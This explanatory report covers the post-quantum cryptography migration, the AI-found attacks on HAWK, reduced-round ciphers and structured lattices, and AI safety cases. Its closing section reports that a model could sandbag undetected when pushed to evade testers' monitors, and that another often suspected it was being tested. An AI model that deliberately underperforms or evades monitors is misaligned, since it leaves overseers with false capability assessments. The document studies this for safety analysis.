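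Engineers have designed *Merkle tree certificates* for the web, which replace most of the signatures with hashes. A certificate authority hashes a large batch of certificates in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. It signs only the root, which browsers can download in advance. A website proves that its certificate belongs to the batch by sending the neighbouring hash at each level. For a million certificates, that means 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The connection itself still needs one signature and one public key, which bring the total to about 4,400 bytes.

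### Why key exchange comes first

Under Mosca's inequality, key exchange takes priority because attackers can record today's traffic and decrypt it later. Key exchange is also easier to migrate, because once a browser and a server support ML-KEM, connections between them are safer even if no one else has upgraded.

A new signature scheme protects nobody until those who check signatures stop accepting the old one. If a bank obtains a post-quantum certificate but browsers still accept elliptic-curve certificates, an attacker with a quantum computer can forge an elliptic-curve certificate in the bank's name. In a downgrade attack, an attacker interferes with the start of a connection so that both sides fall back on an older scheme. Organizations therefore have to switch off the old schemes and then replace passwords and other secrets that those schemes might have exposed, as SiliconANGLE (2026)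 reports. But an organization that switches them off early can no longer connect with customers and suppliers who have not upgraded.

Devices that check software updates with a permanent key need post-quantum signatures from the start. A car or an industrial controller sold today with an elliptic-curve key may still be in use in the 2040s.

### SHA-1

The earlier transition away from SHA-1 shows how long the last stages can take. NIST standardized this hash function in 1995, and many signature schemes used it. An attacker who finds a collision, meaning two documents with the same hash, can get a harmless one signed and attach the signature to the other. Finding a collision in SHA-1's 160-bit hashes by trial and error takes about 2^80 computations.

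In February 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a collision attack on SHA-1 that needed about 2^69 hash computations. That was too many to carry out at the time, but it showed that SHA-1 was weaker than its designers had intended. SHA-2, its replacement, was already a NIST standard. In 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for new signatures by the end of 2010, and it later extended the deadline to the end of 2013.

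Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first actual SHA-1 collision in February 2017, twelve years after the first attack. They used about 2^63 computations to make two different PDF files with the same hash. Certificate authorities had stopped issuing SHA-1 web certificates at the start of 2016, and Chrome had begun rejecting them only a few weeks before the collision. People discovered other uses of SHA-1 by accident. When a developer added the two files to the code repository of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, the repository broke because its software used SHA-1 to recognize duplicate files.

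In 2022 NIST set a deadline of the end of 2030 for removing SHA-1 from its remaining uses, almost 26 years after the first attack. This was a comparatively easy case. SHA-256 hashes are only 12 bytes longer than SHA-1 hashes, and the attacks improved slowly and in public. The web moved off SHA-1 in the twelve years between the first attack and the first collision because a few browser makers could enforce a date, but other uses took longer.

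### The deadlines now in force

NIST published the final version of IR 8547 on 27 October 2026, although many web pages still describe it as a draft. NIST will deprecate quantum-vulnerable public-key schemes after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, data owners may use a deprecated scheme if they assess and accept the risk, but they may not use a disallowed scheme for the purpose in question.

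The 2024 draft was more lenient with long keys. Its table of signature schemes, as reproduced by NAESB, a standards body for the energy industry, deprecated only keys with 112 bits of security, such as 2,048-bit RSA, after 2030. The final version deprecates every approved size of RSA and elliptic-curve key, as Ivezic (2026) explains in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. The change makes sense because longer keys offer hardly any protection against Shor's algorithm.

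The most important US government systems have to move sooner. Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), sets deadlines of the end of 2030 for key establishment and the end of 2031 for signatures. It also orders officials to propose a rule requiring covered contractors to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030, which would extend the deadlines to many private companies.

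Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the detailed instructions two days later in memorandum M-26-15 (Vought, 2026, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). He gave priority to systems whose data will probably still be sensitive in 2030, and told agencies to replace or shut down systems that cannot support the new schemes. The 2035 date for everything else is more flexible, since it takes into account risk and what suppliers offer.

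Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published its own dates in March 2025. EU member states followed in June 2025 with a joint roadmap.

| | Planning | Highest-priority systems | Remaining systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | plans due October 2026 | end of 2030 for key establishment, end of 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
| US national security systems | separate NSA programme | 2030 to 2033 | the same programme |
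| United Kingdom | inventory and initial plan by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| European Union | national first steps by the end of 2026 | end of 2030 | as many as feasible by the end of 2035 |

(The dates for US national security systems come from Cloudflare. The British and European dates are official recommendations and not laws.)

These schedules are ambitious compared with past transitions. NIST found that earlier ones took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full adoption, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Counting from August 2024, that would put full adoption between 2034 and 2044, so meeting even the 2035 deadline would require a transition near the fast end of the range. NIST writes that the deadlines "leave little margin", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*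 (2026).

### How far the migration has got

In December 2026, 73 percent of the connections that people's browsers made to Cloudflare's network used post-quantum key exchange, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. The share was just over half in October 2025, when Cloudflare published *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025*, and more than two-thirds in April 2026. Much of the increase happened without any decision by users, because Google, Apple and other browser makers turned the feature on by default.

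The 73 percent covers only the encrypted connection between a visitor's browser and Cloudflare. Often a second connection runs from Cloudflare to the origin server, which hosts the website, and only 18 percent of origin servers support post-quantum cryptography. An eavesdropper who would gain nothing from recording the first connection may still benefit from recording the same data on the second. Multiplying the two percentages would not give the share of traffic protected along the whole route, because one is a share of connections and the other is a share of servers, some of which are far busier than others. The 73 percent also leaves out automated traffic and everything that does not pass through Cloudflare.

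The corresponding figure for signatures on the public web was effectively zero in early 2026. Google plans for Chrome to accept Merkle tree certificates from early 2027. Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline for being fully post-quantum, including signatures, from 2029 to 2027 because AI-accelerated research had made the migration more urgent.

Adoption is harder to measure in older systems. Tom's Hardware says aviation, healthcare and industrial control are slow to change, but gives no adoption figures for them. The best evidence about government comes from a US Government Accountability Office audit of whether 24 federal agencies had inventoried their vulnerable cryptography, estimated the cost of replacing it and tested the new schemes. MeriTalk reports that none had fully done all three. The audit became public in October 2026 but was done for a restricted report from September 2025,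 so agencies may have made progress since.

Money is probably a smaller obstacle than coordination. Jean-François Bobier of Boston Consulting Group told The Korea Times that the transition could cost an organization 2.5 to 5 percent of one year's IT budget, spread over several years.

### Crypto-agility

Organizations that must find and replace their cryptography now may have to do so again if someone breaks one of the new schemes. Crypto-agility is the ability to replace cryptography without rebuilding the systems that use it. NIST adds that the replacement should preserve security and ongoing operations.

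Programmers avoid writing the name of an algorithm into an application. Instead, the application requests a signature from a library, and a settings file determines which scheme the library uses, so an administrator can change the scheme without new software. Vought recommends this arrangement, along with protocols in which the two sides agree on a scheme at the start of each connection. This flexibility can also help attackers, who may be able to make a system switch to a weaker scheme. Administrators therefore need a way to restrict which schemes a system accepts.

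Being able to change schemes in a settings file does not help much if the new scheme does not fit. A message format that reserves 64 bytes for a signature cannot hold a 2,420-byte one, so designers who want agility have to leave room for schemes that may not exist yet. HQC, the backup for ML-KEM, has public keys and ciphertexts several times larger than ML-KEM's, so a system with room only for ML-KEM could not easily switch to it. Agility also does not protect traffic that attackers have already recorded.

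### Hybrid schemes

A hybrid scheme offers some protection for recorded traffic because it does not depend on a single assumption. In the common version for TLS, the browser and server run an elliptic-curve exchange called X25519 and an ML-KEM exchange side by side. Each exchange produces a shared secret, and both sides use a hash-based function to derive the session key from the two secrets, so an attacker needs both to compute the key. Adding X25519 to the middle version of ML-KEM makes the browser's public value 32 bytes longer, an increase of less than 3 percent.

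In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE combined with X25519 on live connections from Chrome. When Castryck and Decru broke SIKE three years later, anyone who had recorded those connections still could not read them with an ordinary computer, because X25519 also protected them.

The extra protection lasts only until an attacker has a cryptographically relevant quantum computer. After that, X25519 adds nothing and the hybrid is only as strong as ML-KEM.

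### Should the older half be dropped?

In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, was considering a document that would specify the use of ML-KEM alone. Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who worked on the terabyte-long RSA keys, campaigned against the document. His arguments appear in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog.

His most persuasive evidence is that the reference program for ML-KEM has needed three rounds of emergency patches against timing attacks, which recover secrets by measuring how long a computation takes. One problem, KyberSlash, arose because the program divided numbers that depended on the secret key, and some processors take longer to divide some numbers than others. Most ML-KEM libraries needed patches for it. With a hybrid, an attacker who exploits such a flaw still has to break the elliptic-curve exchange.

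Bernstein also argues that lattice attacks keep improving. A 2010 proposal used lattices with 256 dimensions, and its designers estimated that an attack would take about 2^150 operations. Later attacks needed so many fewer operations that FrodoKEM, a descendant of the proposal, uses much larger lattices. He also cites a February 2026 paper claiming that attacks on ML-KEM can save a few bits by exploiting its symmetry. None of these results brings ML-KEM close to being broken, but they make it harder to argue that lattice attacks have stopped improving.

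Bernstein wrote the post in response to a supporter of using ML-KEM alone, who had claimed a day earlier that no known attack using the symmetry did better than general lattice attacks. The February paper, if it is right, contradicts that. The supporter had also claimed that lattices have a worst-case to average-case reduction while RSA and elliptic curves do not. Bernstein shows that this is wrong for elliptic curves. Suppose a program can solve random discrete logarithms on a curve, and someone wants to find s from the point sG. They can pick a random number r, run the program on sG + rG, which is also a random point, and subtract r from the answer to get s. The same method works for every point on the curve that is a multiple of G. For unstructured lattices, Bernstein reports that the best complete proof still needs far more than 10,000 dimensions, while ML-KEM has at most 1,024.

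US agencies are less supportive of hybrids. The NSA says it is confident in the new algorithms and does not require hybrids for national security systems, partly because they add complexity. Vought allows them but calls them "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". NIST also permits them but regards them as temporary because of their complexity, cost and potential security risks. Ivezic reports that hybrid key exchange can pass NIST's official product tests. An organization that adopts a hybrid will also have to migrate again later to remove the older algorithm.

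Both sides worry about faulty software. Advocates of simplicity expect more code to contain more mistakes, while Bernstein expects the newest code to contain the most. Bernstein's argument is stronger for key exchange. Web software already contains X25519 and must keep it until all users have upgraded, so leaving it out of new connections would remove little code. And if ML-KEM turns out to be weak, nobody can go back and protect traffic that was recorded without X25519.

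The case for hybrid signatures is weaker. They require every verifier to check two signatures. For most purposes, users can also replace a signature scheme after someone finds a weakness, if they do it before attackers exploit it. Devices with permanent keys are an exception, but SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions, may suit them better than a hybrid.

Bernstein says that the same document had failed in an earlier IETF vote and that its supporters brought it back without answering the main objections. He is a party to the dispute, and the IETF denies that it makes decisions by voting.

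### What made a planned replacement possible

The migration is slow, but it began before anyone could carry out the attack, partly because the warning was public. Shor published his algorithm in 1994, thirty years before the first post-quantum standards, and researchers have kept publishing most of their estimates of what an attack would require. If an intelligence agency had discovered the algorithm and kept it secret, companies would have had no reason to pay for a replacement.

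Organizations also had something to migrate to. Code-based encryption and hash-based signatures date from the 1970s, and Regev published learning with errors in 2005, so NIST could choose among existing ideas when it opened its competition. Without them, organizations that heeded the warning would have had little choice but to send less over the internet or return to delivering keys by courier.

The migration has moved fastest where vendors can replace the vulnerable parts remotely, as browser makers do with automatic updates, and slowest where the parts are fixed in hardware or belong to many different owners. It also needed someone who could set and enforce a deadline. NIST and the White House can do that for federal agencies and, through purchasing rules, for many of their suppliers. Browser makers have similar power over websites, because a site whose certificate Chrome rejects loses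 most of its visitors.

Bitcoin meets only some of these conditions. Its users have had the same public warning as everyone else, and post-quantum signatures are available to them. But no authority can order owners to move their coins, and nobody can move coins whose keys are lost.

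## Can AI systems weaken the replacement schemes?

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that its AI systems had found a serious weakness in a candidate signature scheme called HAWK. It later reported a quantum algorithm that, in theory, attacks the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Neither result breaks a scheme in use. But the case for every post-quantum scheme rests on capable people having tried and failed to break it, and AI systems can now look for attacks too.

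### The attack on HAWK

HAWK had reached the third round of NIST's search for additional signature schemes. Its signatures are short, about 555 bytes in the smaller proposed version, and it avoids the floating-point arithmetic that complicates FN-DSA.

HAWK disguises the simplest lattice, the grid of points with whole-number coordinates. In a two-dimensional example, the owner picks the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1), which generate the whole grid, as the private key. The owner publishes only their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their dot product, 3. Anyone can calculate that *a* copies of the first vector plus *b* copies of the second have a squared length of 5*a*² + 6*ab* + 2*b*², but they don't know where the vectors point.

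An attacker can undo the disguise by finding combinations of length 1. Here, a = 1 and b = −1 give 5 − 6 + 2 = 1, and a = −1 and b = 2 give 5 − 12 + 8 = 1. These two combinations are the axes of the original grid, and they are enough to forge signatures. Finding them is easy in two dimensions but appears very hard in the hundreds of dimensions that HAWK uses. Cryptographers call this task the lattice isomorphism problem.

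Symmetries can make the search easier. A symmetry of a lattice, or automorphism, moves every grid point onto a grid point without changing any distances. One obvious symmetry reverses every vector, but it doesn't help the attacker. A reflection that reverses one axis and leaves the other unchanged would reveal both axes. Researchers had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a nontrivial symmetry could use it in an attack, but they had not settled whether an attacker could find one efficiently for HAWK's lattice.

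Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, one of the proposed replacement schemes. For HAWK-256, a small version intended as a challenge for attackers, the attack reduces the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, so the larger keys proposed for real use are weakened but remain impractical to break. Restoring their intended strength would require keys twice as long, which Anthropic says would remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK.

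The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, a second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices. The researcher's advice was about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking.

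Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this attack, even though earlier work had shown that a symmetry of this kind would be dangerous. Surviving two rounds of review was therefore weaker evidence of HAWK's strength than it might have seemed.

### Seven rounds of AES

AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, has had far more scrutiny than HAWK. Its 128-bit version scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's security margin. Mythos Preview improved the best attack of its type on the seven-round version.

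The attacker first builds a large table of patterns that could occur in the middle of the cipher, then guesses part of the key, works inwards from known messages and their encryptions, and looks up the result in the table. One stage of the earlier attack required 256 lookups, one for each possible value of an unknown quantity. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so one lookup is enough. Similarly, sorting the letters of the anagrams "tea", "eat" and "ate" always gives "aet". The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other ways to speed up the attack, which is now between 200 and 800 times faster than the earlier one.

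The attack is still impractical because the attacker needs the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages. A machine encrypting a billion messages per second would take more than a quadrillion years to produce them.

Claude at first reported that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting, and Claude then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three more substantive messages, asking for harder and more original work and stopping Claude from switching to another cipher, but offering no cryptographic ideas. The same model went from finding nothing to finding a publishable attack on the same cipher, so a report that an AI system found no weakness means little without a record of how thoroughly it searched.

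Anthropic also described preliminary attacks on weakened versions of other ciphers. For LEA, a cipher for small devices, the best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

### Checking what the models find

Anyone can test the attacks on HAWK-256 and LEA by generating a random key, running the program and checking whether it recovers the key. The AES attack is infeasible to run, so people had to check it on paper. The model took about a week to devise it, and two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic says that checking Claude's results has taken the vast majority of its team's time, and expects human review to become a bottleneck across academic cryptography.

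Computers can do some of this work. If a proof is written in Lean, a language for formal proofs, a computer can check every logical step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, which is a much smaller job but requires expertise. For an attack, they also have to decide whether the theorem applies to the keys people use.

Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits told the Wall Street Journal that quantum attacks are especially hard to check because the machines they need do not exist, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Mistaken claims are common in this area. Chen withdrew his lattice algorithm in 2024, eight days after announcing it. In August 2026 another claimed quantum attack seemed to threaten ML-KEM, but fprox's *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography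 Broken?* later concluded that it was not broken.

### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It exploits the repeating pattern in structured lattices that allows these schemes to have small keys.

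The running time depends on two numbers. ML-KEM's table of coefficients consists of square blocks. The width of a block is the degree, n, and the number of blocks along a side is the rank, k. Ignoring some smaller factors, the algorithm takes about

> n^(poly(k) · log n)

steps, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. This formula comes from CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of 21 cryptographers, several of whom received Anthropic's drafts two weeks before publication. They serve in a personal capacity, as CIRG states on its website. Some have a professional stake in lattices, including Vadim Lyubashevsky, who helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

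If k stays fixed, the running time is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial in n but much more slowly than an exponential. If the running time were n^(log₂ n), for example, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise it from 2^64 to 2^81 steps, and doubling n again would raise it to 2^100. For the same values of n, an exponential attack that takes 2^(n/2) steps would go from 2^128 to 2^256 and then to 2^512.

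ML-KEM and ML-DSA, however, become stronger by increasing k while keeping n at 256. In the three versions of ML-KEM, k is 2, 3 or 4. Increasing k makes the new algorithm's exponent larger. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions. Those versions are supposed to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit cipher, so an attacker would do much better with the methods already known, which are also impractical.

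With n = 256, n^(log₂ n) is only 2^64, so most of the estimated computation must come from poly(k) and from factors that the formula leaves out. Nobody has shown that these can be reduced enough to matter, but the formula alone does not rule it out. CIRG considers it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, but does not know whether they will make the actual standards any easier to break.

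### Unstructured lattices

Anthropic's models found no better quantum or classical attack on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on structured ones. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the other three papers show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. CIRG says some of these findings strengthen the theoretical foundation for unstructured schemes, and counts them as meaningful evidence for their security.

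The same research found an attack on structured lattices, which makes its failure to find one on unstructured lattices more informative, because a model that could not find any attacks would also have failed there. How much more informative depends on how the effort was divided between the two. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each.

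*Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (Gao, Han and Hu, October 2026) complicates the comparison. It describes attacks that run on ordinary computers against schemes modelled on all seven lattice candidates in the third round of NIST's competition, including FrodoKEM, which is unstructured. For the families modelled on FrodoKEM, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the attack takes about 2^(n/(2 ln ln n)) steps. Here n is the number of unknowns in the secret.

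The attack relies on small secrets and errors. The attacker guesses one unknown at a time. Changing the guess alters the squared length of a certain vector by a known amount, and the attacker can detect the difference with a long list of specially chosen random vectors. The same list works for every unknown, so most of the computation goes into building it. Regev's theorem does not cover errors as small as those in the standards, so the attack does not contradict it.

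In theory this is an improvement, because the exponent grows more slowly than n. But ln ln n is about 1.9 for 768 unknowns and only 2.6 for a million, so the improvement grows very slowly, and the formula omits terms that may be large at practical sizes. Gao and colleagues say they have not shown any loss of security for the keys now specified. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to propose ideas and produce candidate derivations, then checked and revised the paper themselves. Academics can therefore already do some of this work with commercial models.

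### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A footnote in CIRG's assessment mentions further attacks on structured lattices. They run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time and use OpenAI's refutation of a well-known conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The footnote gives no specific running times or other details, so the attacks are hard to judge. Much more is public about the refutation itself.

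The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false values meets them all. With n variables, trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. Better algorithms had reduced this to about 2^(cn), with a constant c below 1. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that c cannot be made arbitrarily small. Researchers in many fields then used the conjecture to argue that no fast algorithm exists for their own problems.

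On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic produced a second refutation the same month. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

> 2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)).

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every positive c. The fraction shrinks extremely slowly, though. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 65,536 and 1/2 when n is 2^256, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The constants hidden by the O push the true crossover to even larger n. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that, for general 3-SAT, algorithms of this type offer no gain below about 2^6000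 variables.

The refutation is probably correct. OpenAI says its model found the proof on 16 October and that it checked the proof in Lean the next day. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker bound than the written paper, but that bound still refutes the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an outside review but stressed that their participation was not a certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Their verdict was still pending on 7 November. Among specialists writing that month, Brunner and colleagues treat the hypothesis as false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the preprints "claim to refute" it.

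If the hypothesis is false, theorems that rely on it no longer support their conclusions. Brunner and colleagues show that many of these conclusions still follow, in a slightly weaker form, from a weaker 1990 conjecture that the new algorithms do not contradict. For 3-SAT, the conjecture is that no algorithm runs in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power of n below 1 in the exponent. Where the old hypothesis implied that a problem needs about 2^√n steps, for example, the weaker conjecture implies a bound with an exponent just below √n. This repair is possible because the old hypothesis fails by only a small margin. RSA had no similar repair, because Shor's algorithm reduced the attacker's work to a polynomial number of steps.

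### Lower confidence and a broken scheme

One general assumption about structured lattices is that the time a quantum attack takes grows exponentially with n. Anthropic's algorithm, if correct, disproves this. A weaker assumption, that no quantum attack runs in polynomial time, survives because the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, which grows faster than any polynomial. People who use ML-KEM-768 depend on a more specific assumption, that nobody can break that version with a feasible amount of computation. The new algorithm is slower against ML-KEM-768 than attacks already known, so the best known attack on it has not changed.

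The specific assumption is nevertheless less secure than it was. People believed it partly because researchers had found no way for quantum computers to exploit the symmetry of these lattices. When Chen's algorithm failed in 2024, Gentry could reasonably reply that an attack that doesn't work changes nothing. That reply doesn't apply to Anthropic's algorithm if it is correct, because it works on large enough lattices.

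Recovering a HAWK-256 key takes far fewer operations than its designers had estimated. SIKE failed more completely, because the attack broke every proposed key size on an ordinary computer. The lattice result is much milder than either. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic says it has somewhat less long-term confidence in structured lattices but still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA to be among the strongest public-key algorithms available. Anthropic's view seems a fair reading of the evidence.

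CIRG recommends continuing the migration, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also advised organizations to proceed. The alternative is to keep using RSA and elliptic curves, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. Google's attack on a 256-bit curve needs fewer than 100 million (about 2^26) of the most resource-intensive quantum gates, compared with more than 2^1000 operations for the new attack on ML-KEM.

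The group also recommends the highest security level that each application can support. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, that means a larger k, which makes both Anthropic's attack and older attacks harder to carry out. The group encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations and urges NIST to standardize more of them, even if they are less efficient.

ML-KEM is usually paired with X25519, which adds no protection against an attacker with a large quantum computer. Guarding against a quantum attack on structured lattices therefore requires pairing ML-KEM with a scheme that doesn't rely on them, such as HQC or FrodoKEM.

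### Disclosure and the public reaction

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, the month before publishing it. It announced the result on NIST's public mailing list at the same time as its own post. Disclosure was straightforward because HAWK was only a candidate and no one had to replace it.

The November disclosure was less orderly. Anthropic sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published them two weeks later, but rumours began before publication. On Friday the 27th, Aaronson wrote of a coming breakthrough that would not endanger systems in use. The next day the Guardian reported that AI companies were holding back cryptographic findings that might undermine internet security. On Sunday an Anthropic security engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to CIRG's new website, which set off more speculation. He then said the post was not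 an announcement. Experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

The papers published on Monday were far less alarming than the Guardian's description. The newspaper's sources may have exaggerated them or may have been referring to other findings that remain secret, and outsiders cannot tell which. Hours before the papers came out, two members of Congress, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal agencies on whether advanced AI models could break encryption.

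The NSA then called for a faster migration on 2 December (Shao, 2026, *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems to speed*). Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the call (Chowdhary, 2026, *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*). Their advice is consistent with the lattice result, because the older schemes are still the greater danger.

A practical attack on a widely used scheme would be much harder to handle. Software companies often get about 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer publishes it, but replacing a cryptographic scheme takes years. Publishing the full attack would help criminals and foreign agencies, while keeping it secret would leave most defenders with no reason to hurry. One compromise, which Google chose for its elliptic-curve circuits, is to announce the weakness but withhold the method. That works only until somebody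 else finds the method, which may not take long. Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed OpenAI's announcement within days, though knowing that the hypothesis was false may have helped.

Anthropic raised this problem in July and said solving it would require academia, government and industry. CIRG now offers advice on how to disclose a break and tell those affected. But it has no authority over what companies publish and can review only the findings they choose to share.

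## Which AI safety arguments assume a bounded adversary or a bounded system?

Like security proofs, many AI safety arguments are conditional guarantees, which cover only the systems or attackers in some class C and only if an assumption H holds. Some assume a limit on what the AI system can do. Others assume a limit on what people who might misuse it can do, or on the gap between the system's abilities and those of whoever checks its work. Cryptographers could read about Shor's algorithm decades before anyone could run it on a real key, but an AI developer usually learns that a system no longer belongs to C only by testing it. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on who does the testing and whether they would notice.

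### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that one might contain: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that restrictions prevent it from doing so, that it reliably behaves well, or that a trustworthy AI adviser vouches for it. The paper compares an inability argument to the claim that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant, which holds even if nobody guards the diamond or trusts the robber.

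To show that an AI system is this weak, a team of testers goes through three steps:

1. They list the ways in which users, or the system itself, could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted it.
2. For each one, they design a *proxy task*, a safe exercise that the system would have to manage if it could do the real thing.
3. They train the system further on examples of the proxy tasks, which is known as fine-tuning, and check that it still fails them.

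For example, a system might earn money online and use it to run more and more copies of itself. One proxy task for this is to open an account on a website that pays people for small jobs. The full argument is then:

> If a system fails the proxy tasks after fine-tuning, the chance of a catastrophe is at most ε. This bound assumes that every feasible route to catastrophe involves those tasks, that fine-tuning brings out what the system can do, and that the system is no more capable in use than it was in testing.

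The last condition can fail even if nobody changes the model. Clymer and colleagues point out that better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools or work through a problem in stages, has often made existing models much more capable. They therefore want developers to show a margin of safety by testing whether the system also fails easier versions of the tasks.

Inability arguments, which claim that a system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, have been rated as strong evidence but poor at scaling. A system that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities, so the argument stops holding as systems become more useful. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) also predict that inability arguments will fail as systems improve.

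*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops an inability argument for cyberattacks. In its main example, a technically skilled person with no security expertise uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. Testers first measure how well such non-experts do without the model, and how well cybersecurity apprentices do. The model passes if its help does not raise the non-experts to the apprentices' level. Testers focus on the easiest ways to cause harm, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

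The most useful part of the template is its list of *defeaters*, the reasons the argument might fail. Testers may choose tasks the model does badly on, because their employer wants to release it. A foreign government may have a private collection of software flaws and could train the model on better examples than the testers have. Nobody can test for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so the developer has to watch for them after release and be willing to withdraw a profitable product. Goemans and colleagues also assume they have thought of every important reason a test might understate a model's abilities, and admit they have no evidence for this. Goldreich defended security proofs because they show exactly which assumption to test, and the same defense applies to the template.

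One assumption of an inability argument is that tests reveal what a system can do, and developers now have less reason to take that for granted. Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely in 2024 that the models of the day could *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test. In September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company's new model GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. Anthropic found that its November model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict (Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Neither finding shows that a model has hidden a dangerous ability.

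### How OpenAI's inability claim lapsed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines two cybersecurity thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches *Critical* if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if, given a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

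OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High capability threshold, and also during development for those that reach Critical. Below High, OpenAI can rely on the model's inability to cause severe harm. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI therefore decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold, although it also wants to sell the model.

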